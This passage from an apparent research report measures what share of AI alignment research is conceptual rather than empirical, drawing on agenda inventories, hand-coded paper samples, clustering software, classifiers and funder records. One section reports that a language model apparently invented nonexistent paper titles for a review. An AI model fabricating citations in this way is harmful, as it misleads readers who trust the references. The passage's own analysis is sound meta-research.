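Conceptual papers also appear in agendas that look entirely empirical. The control agenda is labelled engineering and behavioural, but seven of its 22 outputs have "safety case" in the title. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. It may draw on experiments, but a sketch of one is mostly reasoning about what the experiments would have to show. Carlsmith's essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* is listed under "Model specs and constitutions", another agenda with an engineering label, and the philosopher David Chalmers has a paper under "Other interpretability".

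The inventory lists 707 outputs outside Theory. If one in ten of those is conceptual, that adds 71 to the 65 in Theory and raises the conceptual share of all outputs from 8% to 18%. The one-in-ten rate is an assumption, and checking it would require reading the papers.

### Counting by approach label

The approach labels give a lower figure than the sections do. The labels have to be gathered from several places, because one forum copy of the review shows them for only 34 of the 69 agendas. Arb Research's copy has labels for many of the others, including chain-of-thought monitoring, which is labeled engineering. The website adds one more, where *Pragmatic interpretability* (Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025) labels that agenda cognitive.

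Together these cover 61 agendas with 710 outputs, and the table counts only those. An agenda with two labels counts half towards each.

| Approach label | Agendas | Share of agendas | Listed outputs | Share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 26 | 43% | 250.5 | 35% |
| Engineering | 16.5 | 27% | 195 | 27% |
| Behavioural | 15 | 25% | 236 | 33% |
| Maths/philosophy | 2.5 | 4% | 19.5 | 3% |
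| "Varies" | 1 | 2% | 9 | 1% |

Only three agendas in the table have the maths/philosophy label, and all three are under Theory. "High-actuation spaces" uses category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, to describe an AI system's goals independently of the hardware it runs on. "Behavior alignment theory" tries to prove what powerful AI systems would tend to do. "Heuristic explanations", which formalises accounts of how a network computes its outputs, also has the cognitive label.

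Five of the other six Theory agendas are labelled "cognitive": agent foundations, tiling agents, asymptotic guarantees, natural abstractions and the learning-theoretic agenda. The sixth, on other aspects of corrigibility, is labelled "varies". So 34 of Theory's 65 outputs have the same label as experiments that look for lies in a model's internal activity.

By this measure, conceptual work is about a third of what the section headings suggest. Its share falls from 13% to 4% of agendas and from 8.4% to 2.7% of outputs. It makes up between 0.2% and 0.8% of FTEs.

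Labelling the eight unlabelled agendas could change this a little. Six of them, including synthetic training data and tests of whether models can hide messages in text, are unlikely to be maths/philosophy. The other two, "Theory for aligning multiple AIs" and "Aligning to the social contract", could plausibly be. If both were, the conceptual share of outputs would be 5.4%, still less than Theory's.

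An incomplete set of labels distorts the result. The forum copy with 34 labels happens to show all three for maths/philosophy but only about half of the others, so counting agendas from that copy alone would give a conceptual share of 7% instead of 4%.

The section headings are a better guide than the labels to how much alignment research is conceptual. The learning-theoretic agenda aims at a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, and work on asymptotic guarantees tries to prove that a safety process would succeed given enough data, training time and capacity. Both rely on proofs, so they are conceptual, but they are labelled cognitive, presumably because Ngo's table lists agent foundations in the cognitivist row. Counting only the work labelled maths/philosophy as conceptual would therefore leave out most of the theorists.

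### Wide ranges and repeated names

A quarter of the FTE estimates, 16 of 64, have an upper bound ten times the lower one. The share is higher in theory, where six of the eight estimates are "1-10", a range that could describe either a lone researcher or a fair-sized institute. The entry for tiling agents gives this range but names only one person, Abram Demski.

The total depends considerably on which central value is used for each of these ranges. Summing the midpoints, with 5.5 for a range of 1 to 10, puts Theory at about 44 FTEs. If the team thought in orders of magnitude, the middle of 1 to 10 is nearer 3, and the sum is about 29.

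The only direct check comes from a comment on the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024*. Altair's entry also had an estimate of 1 to 10, and he replied that he would put the figure at 2, averaged over the year. He listed five people, so most of them must have been part-time or there for only part of the year. If 2 were typical of the six Theory agendas with the same range, the section would have 20 to 25 FTEs, towards the bottom of its 14 to 73. This is one group in one year, and a small one, so it's weak evidence about the others. (Altair also disputed some of the entry's other tags. He objected in particular to the statement that his research was aimed at the worst case.)

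The sums also count some people more than once, most clearly in interpretability. "Pragmatic interpretability" and "Other interpretability" have the same ten names and the same estimate, 30 to 60 FTEs. If the team had the same researchers in mind both times, the total is 30 to 60 FTEs too high, which is about the size of the Theory section. The ten names also include Chalmers and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, neither of whom can be working on interpretability full time.

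Double-counting probably explains part of the gap between the 1,642 to 3,372 FTEs here and the 604 in McAleese's table, though the post-training teams under iterative alignment also explain much of it. It is unclear whether double-counting raises or lowers the conceptual share. Demski appears under agent foundations and tiling agents, Sam Eisenstat under agent foundations and natural abstractions, and John Wentworth under natural abstractions and behaviour alignment theory. In such small agendas, a few repeated names can make up a large part of the estimate.

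### Work that never reaches the list

Arb Research uses only public information, mainly papers and blog posts. It tried to include early-stage work that is hard to follow from outside, but admits that it generally fails to and mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems someone can already write a paper about. It adds that the omission of a paper or researcher is not strong evidence that they are irrelevant.

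The review doesn't cover private documents, which could make it undercount conceptual work more than experiments. A researcher who is still trying to state a problem clearly may produce only private documents in a year, while an experimenter usually has results to report. The team also leaves out strategy and most work on restraining AI capabilities. Carlsmith counts overall strategies as conceptual research, so by his definition the team deliberately excludes some conceptual work.

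AI companies also leave a lot of their work unpublished, and that work is more likely to be empirical. Arb Research notes that OpenAI's system cards, the documents it publishes alongside its models, now contain much of its public safety work. A 60-page card would count as one output at most. The two kinds of gap bias the estimate in opposite directions, and the inventory doesn't show which is larger.

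The sources probably overrepresent theory somewhat. The team went through every post on the Alignment Forum, where agent foundations researchers tend to publish. They found academic papers using keywords and a list of known safety researchers, so, like McAleese, they could easily have missed academics who don't call their work safety research.

### Wrong titles and wrong authors

Soon after publication, a commenter from AE Studio, a company with its own entry in the review, pointed out that all three papers listed for it had nonexistent titles. The links led to real work by the company under other names. The entry also cited a nonexistent critique, *The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage*, with placeholder text in its web address. The commenter suspected that a language model had made up the titles and didn't know how many other entries had the same problem.

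The team corrected the titles. When another reader asked how much AI had helped with the post, they replied that they had written the review entirely themselves, and pointed to their description of how they used language models. They had described giving the models one simple task at a time and watching the results closely, but they evidently didn't watch closely enough to catch the wrong titles.

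Like AE Studio's entry, the one on synthetic data for alignment contains errors. In one copy of the review, it lists eight papers, and at least six have authors who conflict with other listings of the same papers. For instance, that copy credits *Inoculation Prompting* to Said Boulite and others in this entry, but to Nevan Wichers and others in the section on that technique. For four more papers, the other forum copy lists different authors, who match the people named at the top of the entry.

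These errors don't change the totals. AE Studio's entry has three outputs both before and after the correction, and a wrong author doesn't move a paper from one agenda to another. The errors would matter to someone who classified each paper by its title. *Learning Representations of Alignment*, one of the three titles that didn't exist, could be mistaken for theory, whereas AE Studio's entry describes its approach as an empirical search.

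## Papers classified by human readers

Readers can usually tell whether a paper's conclusions rest on experiments or on argument, which is hard to judge reliably from titles and agenda headings. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh read 383 papers on AI safety and counted how many were theoretical and how many were applied. About a third of the papers in their chart are theoretical, a much higher share than the headcounts or the agenda inventory suggest, but the chart covers only half of the 383 papers and a very wide field. Other researchers have also sorted safety papers by hand, but by topic or research practice, so we can only guess the split between empirical and conceptual work from their results.

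### Choosing the 383 papers

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases that index mostly peer-reviewed research from many disciplines. They finished searching on 1 November 2023. To come up in the search, a paper needed three kinds of term in its title, abstract or author keywords:

- a term for AI, such as "machine learning" or "AGI"
- a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align"
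- a word connected with some stage of a system's life, such as "design", "train", "deploy" or "delete"

The third condition probably excluded few papers, because either "model" or "system" satisfied it and most machine-learning abstracts contain at least one of those words. The second condition affected the sample far more. It was satisfied by "robust", a standard word for methods that tolerate bad data, which helps explain why noise and outliers became the largest topic.

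The databases returned 2,666 papers. The two authors added 117 more by snowball sampling, following citations outwards from 11 influential papers. They screened the titles and abstracts, then read the remaining papers in full. They dropped papers that weren't mainly about AI, didn't present safe AI as a clear motivation, or applied only to one narrow use. They kept about 14% of the candidates.

### Theoretical and applied papers

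The chart of theoretical and applied work also separates papers that propose a concrete algorithm from those that don't.

| | Concrete algorithm | No concrete algorithm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | 15 | 49 | 64 |
| Applied | 102 | 25 | 127 |
| Total | 117 | 74 | 191 |

Theoretical papers make up 34% of this total, but 191 is only half of 383, and the authors don't explain the gap. They note in the caption that some papers appear in more than one group, but double-counting would make the total too high. The theoretical share would be about 17% if all the missing papers were applied, and about 67% if they were all theoretical.

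Neither extreme is likely. Kasirzadeh (2025) wrote in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* that roughly two-thirds of the 383 papers propose or empirically test concrete techniques for reducing risk. That matches the applied share in the chart, so she presumably thinks the chart represents the whole sample. However, "propose or test" is a looser description than "applied".

A second chart divides all 383 papers among ten methods. The last column of this table is an inference from the authors' descriptions.

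| Method | Typical content | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Applied algorithms | New algorithms tested on data | Empirical |
| Agent simulations | Safer ways to train agents, tested in simulation | Empirical |
| Real-world testing | Trials with robots and other physical systems | Empirical |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Studies of how networks reach their outputs | Empirical |
| Analysis frameworks | Benchmarks, datasets, ways to find weaknesses | Mostly empirical |
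| Theoretical algorithms | Algorithms with proofs about how they behave | Conceptual (formal theory) |
| Theoretical frameworks | Definitions and arguments, some of them mathematical | Conceptual |
| Philosophical research | Value alignment, the legal status of AI systems | Conceptual |
| Design frameworks | Procedures for working out safety requirements | Unclear |
| Literature reviews | Surveys of existing or hypothetical problems | Depends on the review |

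Applied algorithms are the largest group. Theoretical algorithms account for 34 papers, or 8.9%, which the authors round to about 10%. These papers prove, for example, that an algorithm's error stays below some bound or that an agent will respect a constraint, and they often include no experiments.

Most of the proofs in the 10% seem to concern ordinary machine learning and control engineering, so the figure does not measure the share of theory in alignment research. The mathematics closest to agent foundations, such as proofs about whether a rational agent would accept correction, belongs mainly under theoretical frameworks. When the authors sorted the papers by risk instead, they put such work in the smallest of eight groups, "undesirable behavior".

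The authors count literature reviews as theoretical and say they make up a substantial portion of the research. Reclassifying reviews of experiments as empirical would therefore lower the 34% theoretical share, though nobody can say by how much without knowing how many reviews the chart includes.

A paper's category can also differ from how other people would classify it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh cite the 2018 debate proposal as an example of agent simulations, while Carlsmith calls it conceptual.

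### What the search leaves out

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh relied on the two databases and so excluded nearly all forum posts and most preprints and company reports. Snowball sampling recovered some influential preprints but supplied only 4% of the candidates.

The gaps probably distort the split in opposite directions, as in the agenda inventory. Leaving out forum posts lowers the conceptual share, while leaving out company reports, which mostly describe experiments, raises it.

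Keyword searches remove papers for a different reason, their wording, and are likely to miss theory more often than experiments. Researchers who care a great deal about alignment may still describe a theorem about ideal reasoning, such as those in the 2016 paper by Garrabrant and colleagues, in purely mathematical terms, without the words "safe", "robust" or "align". An experimenter who attacks a chatbot to test its defences will almost certainly use at least one of those words.

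An earlier count, *AI safety* (2020), had a similar problem. Juric, Sandic and Brcic counted publications from 1985 to 2019 in Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar. They wrote a search for each of 11 topics, including value alignment, fairness and interpretability, and adjusted the searches until about 90% of the sampled results were relevant. They dropped verifiability because every search they tried returned too many irrelevant results. Verification often involves proving that a system has some property, so dropping it may well have excluded theoretical work.

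The 90% also measures only the irrelevant papers that got in. It doesn't measure the relevant ones that the searches missed.

Juric and colleagues did not read all the papers they counted, and their totals can't show whether a paper about value alignment contains a theorem or an experiment. They noted that much interesting work appears only in preprints or blogs, and that MIRI had decided to keep most of its research private for security reasons. They called for more concrete empirical work, though they had no figure for how much of the existing work was empirical.

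In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh expanded the original 383 papers to 1,780 safety papers, collected up to July 2025. They added 1,397 papers from the websites of 35 laboratories and other sources, as well as individual researchers. The original sample is only 22% of the new collection, which suggests that the first search missed many papers, although part of the growth comes from the extra 20 months.

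For this larger set they used titles and abstracts, and coded the risks that papers address and the remedies they propose. They didn't publish a new split between theoretical and applied work. If a third of the original papers are theoretical and none of the additions are, the theoretical share of the full set would be about 7%. The additions include papers from MIRI, so the true share is presumably higher. They have released the annotated dataset, so another team could classify the papers by method without repeating the search. The dataset excludes blog posts because they lacked usable metadata.

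### Papers from three AI companies

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) covered some of the company research missing from the peer-reviewed sample. They looked for papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. A paper qualified if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author listed the company as an affiliation. It also had to concern "safe AI development", which they defined more broadly than alignment, as building systems unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents.

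They found 80 papers and gave each one the single category that fitted it best.

| Category | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous abilities) | 2 | 3% |
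| Model organisms of misalignment (deliberately misaligned models for study) | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0% |

None of these categories corresponds to conceptual work. The nearest is safety by design, which includes attempts to prove that a system will behave in certain ways. It has only 2 papers, or 3% of the companies' safety papers, but other categories could also contain conceptual papers. Delaney and colleagues give debate as an example of research on human feedback, so a paper arguing for a new debate scheme would have gone into that category, the largest, alongside experiments in training chatbots.

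A programming error also affected the total. The authors' code had wrongly excluded some relevant papers, and fixing it raised the total by almost a third. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, the summary on the website of the authors' institute (IAPS), gives 61 papers, the count from before the correction.

The figures are now mainly useful as history. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on controlling untrusted AIs, whereas Arb Research's 2025 inventory lists 22 outputs on control, although these come from all kinds of organisations. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is a newer count, covering 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities up to March 2025. Strauss, Moure and colleagues used a language model to help sort the papers into eight subcategories, which again describe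 subjects more than methods.

### Newer samples coded for other purposes

Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University preregistered a study of alignment papers, meaning he publicly filed its plan in advance, and reported the first results in 2026. The plan, described in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026), is to draw at least 30 papers at random from four strata: reinforcement learning from human feedback, red-teaming and safety evaluation, mechanistic interpretability, and robustness. Two people will then answer five yes-or-no questions about each paper.

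So far Navaie has published only a pilot of ten papers, which he coded alone.

| What he looked for | Papers that had it |
|---|---|
| Results for worst-case or adversarial conditions | 4 of 10 |
| Transparency and disclosure | 1 of 10 |
| Independent verification of the main claim | 0 of 10 |
| An explicit discussion of remaining risk or uncertainty | 9 of 10 |
| Complete reporting | 1 of 10 |

None of the questions covers the split between conceptual and empirical work, and the full study can't measure it either. All four strata consist mainly of experimental research, and Navaie didn't include one for theory. The questions also suit experiments better than arguments. He counts a replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study as independent verification, but readers verify a proof by checking its steps, so a sound theorem could easily score zero.

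Thirty papers would be too few for a precise estimate even if Navaie had drawn them from the whole field and coded their methods. If 3 of the 30 were conceptual, the 95% confidence interval, calculated as he does for his pilot, would run from about 3% to 26%.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read a larger sample by hand. They started from four highly cited papers, including two on training assistants to be helpful and harmless, and found 576 papers that cite them. They kept the 94 that treat values as a central concern. They asked what each paper means by "values" and found that most don't define the term. Measuring the conceptual share from these 94 papers would probably give a low figure, because all four starting papers report training experiments and experimenters are the most likely to cite them.

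### How far readers agree

Researchers often use Cohen's kappa to measure how consistently two readers classify the same papers. It compares their actual agreement with the agreement expected if each reader had used each label as often as they did, but on papers picked at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

In this invented example, two readers classify 100 papers.

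| | Second reader: conceptual | Second reader: empirical |
|---|---|---|
| First reader: conceptual | 8 | 5 |
| First reader: empirical | 5 | 82 |

The readers agree on 90 papers. Each of them calls 13 papers conceptual and 87 empirical. By chance, both would say "conceptual" for 0.13 × 0.13 = 1.7% of papers and "empirical" for 0.87 × 0.87 = 75.7%, so they would agree on about 77.4% anyway. Kappa is the part of the remaining distance that they actually covered:

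(0.90 − 0.774) / (1 − 0.774) ≈ 0.56

Raw agreement is much higher than kappa here because empirical papers are so common. If each reader had called half of the papers conceptual and they had still agreed on 90, kappa would have been 0.80.

Both readers would report a conceptual share of 13%, even though they agree on only 8 of the 18 papers that either of them called conceptual. The totals match because each reader called five of the ten disputed papers conceptual. If the first reader had called all ten conceptual and the second had called them all empirical, agreement would still be 90% and kappa would barely change, to 0.57, but the first reader would report 18% and the second 8%. A study of the split therefore needs to publish each reader's totals as well as kappa.

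Navaie reports a kappa of 0.79, but for a separate audit of eight papers against his proposed research standards, not for sorting papers by method. His ten-paper pilot can't have a kappa because only one person coded it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh give no agreement figure for their 383 papers. They accept that their judgement introduced some bias, but argue that the sample is large enough for the effect to be minimal. A large sample does reduce the effect of random mistakes, but it doesn't help if the readers consistently lean one way, for instance by treating every paper with both a proof and a test as applied.

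Delaney and colleagues checked their labels with a language model and changed some as a result, but they don't give an agreement figure in their account of the method. Smart and colleagues chose which papers to include by consensus, which settles disagreements without recording how many there were.

### Papers, authors and hours

Even if every reader agreed on every label, the result would measure each category's share of output, not of researchers' time. These shares can differ more when papers have unequal numbers of authors.

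In a hypothetical sample of two papers, a conceptual paper has one author and an experimental paper has 12. Conceptual work is half of the papers but only 1 of the 13 authors, or 8%. If the theorist spent one month on the paper and each experimenter spent six, conceptual work is 1 of 73 months, or about 1%. If the theorist spent two years and each experimenter spent one month, it is 24 of 36 months, or 67%. Counting authors instead of papers, to correct for team size, would make the estimated share of work more accurate in the first case but much less accurate in the second.

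Strauss and colleagues use fractional counting to divide each paper among its authors' institutions. This lowers the count of generative AI papers from 6,104 to 3,578 for universities and from 2,157 to 1,527 for companies, which raises the companies' share from 26% to 30%.

The same rule would do little to help estimate the split between conceptual and empirical work. It divides each paper among its authors' employers, so a theorist's solo paper and a 12-author experiment would still each count as one paper if all their authors worked at institutions in the study.

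## Papers sorted by software

People can read and sort a few hundred papers themselves, but the largest count of AI safety research covers more than 50,000. Software can sort that many, though it has mostly sorted them by subject. Some newer programs label methods, but their mistakes matter a lot when a category is small, as conceptual work seems to be.

### How a program groups papers

A clustering program first turns each document into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The simplest way is to count words. Here are the counts for three invented abstracts.

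| Abstract | reward | preference | logic | theorem | experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a theorem about learning from rewards | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B: an experiment on learning from rewards | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C: a theorem about logical reasoning | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two of these vectors point the same way and 0 when they share no words. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. For A and B this gives 13 / (√14 × √14) ≈ 0.93. A and C share only the word "theorem", so their similarity is 1 / (√14 × √17) ≈ 0.06. A program would therefore group the theorem about rewards with the experiment on rewards and put the other theorem elsewhere.

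Newer programs use a neural network to represent each document as hundreds of numbers, none of which stands for a single word. One such network, SPECTER, was trained on citations to give similar numbers to papers that cite each other. Researchers mostly cite work on their own subject, so this training probably makes the software even more likely to group papers by subject.

Another program, such as UMAP, can then squeeze the vectors into fewer dimensions while trying to keep neighbours close together. The grouping itself often uses a method called k-means:

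1. Choose a number of groups, k, and place that many centres among the documents.
2. Assign each document to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average position of its documents.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups stop changing.

The method always returns k groups, even if there are no natural gaps between the documents. A person then has to look at what is in each group and name it.

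### Five clusters from 2022

In *Researching Alignment Research*, Kirchner and colleagues (2022) applied SPECTER, UMAP and k-means to arXiv papers and Alignment Forum posts. They got five clusters containing 3,201 documents in total.

| Cluster | Main subject | Documents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment | 567 | 18% |
| Alignment foundations | Basic concepts and formal groundwork | 988 | 31% |
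| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 | 19% |
| AI governance | Policy and institutions | 383 | 12% |
| Value alignment | Human preferences and how to learn them | 670 | 21% |

They also found that the field was growing quickly, with several subfields emerging at the same time. The mix of clusters is mainly of historical interest because most safety papers are newer. In a 2026 count of papers at three large conferences, described below, only 5% date from 2022 or earlier.

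The foundations cluster is an imperfect measure of the conceptual share. Using it gives 31%, or 35% without governance, compared with the 2% in McAleese's clearly conceptual categories and the 8% of outputs in Arb Research's Theory section. Some of the difference comes from the choice of sources. In *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI*, a forum summary of the project, Kirchner and colleagues note that most foundations work appeared on the Alignment Forum. Even a short forum post counts as one document, the same as a paper based on a year of experiments.

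The bigger problem is that the clusters don't separate methods. A proof about reward learning could easily end up under agent alignment, and an experiment that tests a foundational idea under foundations. Even so, Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024) add the tag "Empirical" to agent alignment when they list the five clusters in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*. The tag may fit most of the cluster, but the software did not measure whether papers were empirical.

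Kirchner and colleagues also trained a classifier to find alignment articles missing from their collection. Its AUC was 0.75, which means it would score a random alignment article higher than a random other article about three times in four. The classifier tests whether an article belongs to the field, so it gives no information about method either.

Others have had trouble with automatic grouping too. Arb Research tried using an AI system to derive its agendas and was unhappy with the results. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh ran topic-modelling software on 3,550 papers on AI safety and AI ethics and mapped which terms occur together. They found both methods too coarse for comparing individual risks, so they coded the papers by hand.

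They also measured how similar the vectors of safety and ethics papers were each year, and found that the two fields were converging. But they caution that generative AI tools may be partly responsible, by making scientific writing more uniform. If so, part of the convergence is in wording and may not reflect a change in the research.

### The Observatory's count

The largest automated count of safety papers comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 English-language articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* changed the period to 2019–2024. The updated Almanac page lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author, or 21% of the total, which implies a total of roughly 56,000.

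The two totals are not a reliable measure of growth. In the earlier edition, 30% of the articles, or about 13,500, had American authors. The American count is lower in the new edition, even though it covers 2024 instead of 2018 and 2024 had far more research. ETO says it has improved its data on authors' employers, which may explain the drop.

ETO's *Documentation* describes how its staff built the classifier. They read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as relevant to AI safety or not. Other researchers at the Center independently marked 256 of these, and the two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time. ETO then wrote 83 rough rules, 69 based on particular words, text patterns or dates and 14 based on groups of similar articles. It used the rules to give provisional labels to the 2,806 articles and 15,000 more that nobody had read, then trained the final model on those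 labels.

Of the articles the model flagged, staff had marked 73.1% as relevant (its precision). The model found 79.8% of the relevant articles (its recall).

The Almanac breaks its totals down by country, organisation and citations, but not by method. Labelling the 56,000 articles by method would still give a poor guide to alignment research because of how ETO defines AI safety. The definition includes explainability and unwanted bias, but normally leaves out research agendas and theoretical arguments about what fairness or ethics should mean. Articles whose main contribution is to reframe a problem or pose questions for later research are also "less likely" to qualify.

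*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 paper that set out five research problems, is largely a research agenda, so a strict reading of the definition would exclude it. ETO's rules also exclude some experimental work, since articles that rely heavily on benchmark gains are less likely to count. But the exclusions seem to affect conceptual work more.

### Counts from the large conferences

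Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes papers with whom. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to check whether each paper belonged, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

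Of these papers, 2,874 (45%) matched only safety keywords, 2,959 (46%) matched only ethics keywords, and 609 (9.5%) matched both. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations were within either safety or ethics.

The 609 papers are sometimes called "mixed-methods", which could mislead readers looking for the split between empirical and conceptual work. The label means only that a paper used vocabulary from both lists. A paper containing only theorems would be labeled "mixed" if its abstract mentioned both robustness and fairness.

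Only 9.5% of papers are mixed, but 51% of authors with at least two papers are, because one paper of the other kind is enough to make an author mixed. Counting methods by the same rule would probably also give many more mixed researchers than mixed papers.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 LessWrong post, gives a newer and finer breakdown. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model, read the title and abstract of every paper accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences. It labelled 2,328 of the 55,794 papers as AI safety and assigned each of those to one of 17 topics. The largest topic was interpretability, with 657 papers. Agent foundations had 27, or 1.2% of the safety papers.

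Adding strategy and forecasting (8 papers) and policy and governance (26) brings the total to 61 papers, or 2.6%. These categories still sort papers by topic rather than method, though, so a proof about scalable oversight would presumably count under scalable oversight. The sample also includes only papers accepted by a machine-learning conference, and most agent foundations research appears elsewhere.

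The post explains the rubric and includes the model's reasoning for each paper, but doesn't give an error rate. If the model had wrongly put just 1% of the other 2,301 papers under agent foundations, those errors would account for 23 of the 27 papers in that group.

### Language models that label methods

Several teams have measured how well language models classify scientific papers, though none of these tests used alignment papers. *On the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Automating Categorization* (2025) tested how well models assign 59,344 abstracts to broad research areas. The best accuracy was 82%, for subjects only.

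*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) is closer to what a census would need. The researchers used GPT-5.4-mini to label several features of each research idea, including its type of method. Two of them checked the labels for ideas from 150 papers, and the average kappa between model and human was 0.81 for method. That is high, but they had used the same 150 papers to calibrate their categories, so agreement could be lower on unfamiliar papers. The checkers also saw the model's labels before choosing their own, which may have raised agreement because people tend to accept a plausible label.

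*When AI Meets Science* (2026) used a model to classify papers from many disciplines by whether they use research methods at all. Compared with the labels human coders agreed on, the model's precision was 90.5% and its recall was 99.1%. The coders agreed on only 79.1% of papers.

Those scores are for recognising papers with methods. A count of conceptual work would depend more on recognising papers without methods, which the model did less well. The researchers used an earlier automatic classification to draw roughly equal numbers of papers with no methods, with AI methods and with other methods. If about two thirds of the papers they checked were flagged as using methods, the published scores imply that the model recognised only about 84% of the papers without any. "No methods" is also an imperfect match for conceptual work, because mathematical proof could reasonably count as a method.

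### Why a rare category is easy to miscount

Two rates determine how far an automated count is from the true count. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of conceptual papers that the program tags as conceptual. Specificity is the share of all other papers that the program leaves untagged.

The papers tagged as conceptual are a mixture of correct tags and false alarms:

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

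Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a program tags 12% of 1,000 papers as conceptual and has a sensitivity of 80%. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Specificity | Correct tags | False alarms | True conceptual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 111 | 9 | 13.9% |
| 95% | 75 | 45 | 9.3% |
| 90% | 23 | 97 | 2.9% |
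| 88% | 0 | 120 | 0% |

The program tags 120 papers as conceptual in every row, but the true conceptual share ranges from zero to more than the observed 12%. Small changes in specificity matter this much because most papers are empirical, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. At 99% specificity, the missed conceptual papers outnumber the false alarms, so the true share is higher than the observed one.

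Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether the program's conceptual tags are correct. In the 90% row, the program labels about 90% of papers correctly, but four out of five of its conceptual tags are wrong. A program that labeled every paper empirical would be 97% accurate.

Knowing which row applies also takes a lot of hand-labelled papers. Suppose a team checks 150 papers, of which 132 are empirical, and the program wrongly tags 7 of those 132 as conceptual. The estimated specificity is 95%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 89% to 97%. If the program tags 12% of all papers as conceptual and its sensitivity is 80%, the true conceptual share could be from about 2% to 12%, even before allowing for uncertainty about the sensitivity.

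Error rates measured on one set of papers may also not apply to another. ETO's published scores include an average F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) for safety and non-safety articles together. These scores imply that about 31% of the articles in its test were about safety and that its classifier's specificity was about 87%. At that specificity, the classifier would wrongly flag about 13% of non-safety AI articles, but it flags only about 2% of all AI articles. With these numbers, the formula gives a true share of minus 16%, which is impossible.

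The likely explanation is that ETO's staff deliberately labelled articles that looked as if they might be about safety, so the irrelevant ones were harder to rule out than a typical AI article. The classifier's specificity is probably much higher on AI research as a whole, but the test can't measure how much higher.

A census of methods could avoid this problem by drawing its hand-checked papers at random from the collection it covers, with one sample from the tagged papers and one from the untagged. In the 95% row, about 62% of the tagged papers and 2% of the untagged ones are conceptual, so the true share is 0.12 × 62% + 0.88 × 2%, or roughly 9%. The untagged sample would need to be large. If someone read 100 untagged papers and found 2 conceptual ones, the confidence interval would run from about 0.6% to 7%, so the papers the program missed could add between half a percentage point and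 6 points to the conceptual share.

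## Grant records and funder databases

Funders publish whom they pay and how much, but none of the public lists described below seems to label grants by method. There also doesn't appear to be a published tally of AI safety grants that separates empirical from conceptual work, so anyone who wants a conceptual share has to sort the grants first. Sorting 20 technical grants from one funder's 2025 list gives a conceptual share of 40% by number and 24% by money, far above the 2% in McAleese's clearly conceptual categories. Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of funder.

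### What the public records contain

**Coefficient Giving**, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder. In 2025, each entry in its database had a title, an organisation, a focus area, an amount and a date. One entry is a $3.6 million grant to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for "AI Trends and Impacts Research", under the focus area "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". A reader can't tell from this entry whether the work counts as technical safety research or whether it involves experiments. Some grants are also missing. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest, puts Coefficient Giving's public AI safety grants at $400 million for 2025, but its compiler doesn't know how much the nonpublic ones would add.

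**The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)** recommends grants funded mostly by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its latest published list is in the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), which covers most of the recommendations from that year's round. Each row gives the source of the money, the recipient, what each panel of evaluators recommended, the total, the charity that receives the payment, and a purpose. The purpose is always "General support", sometimes followed by the name of a project or researcher. SFF plans to announce its 2026 recommendations in the autumn.

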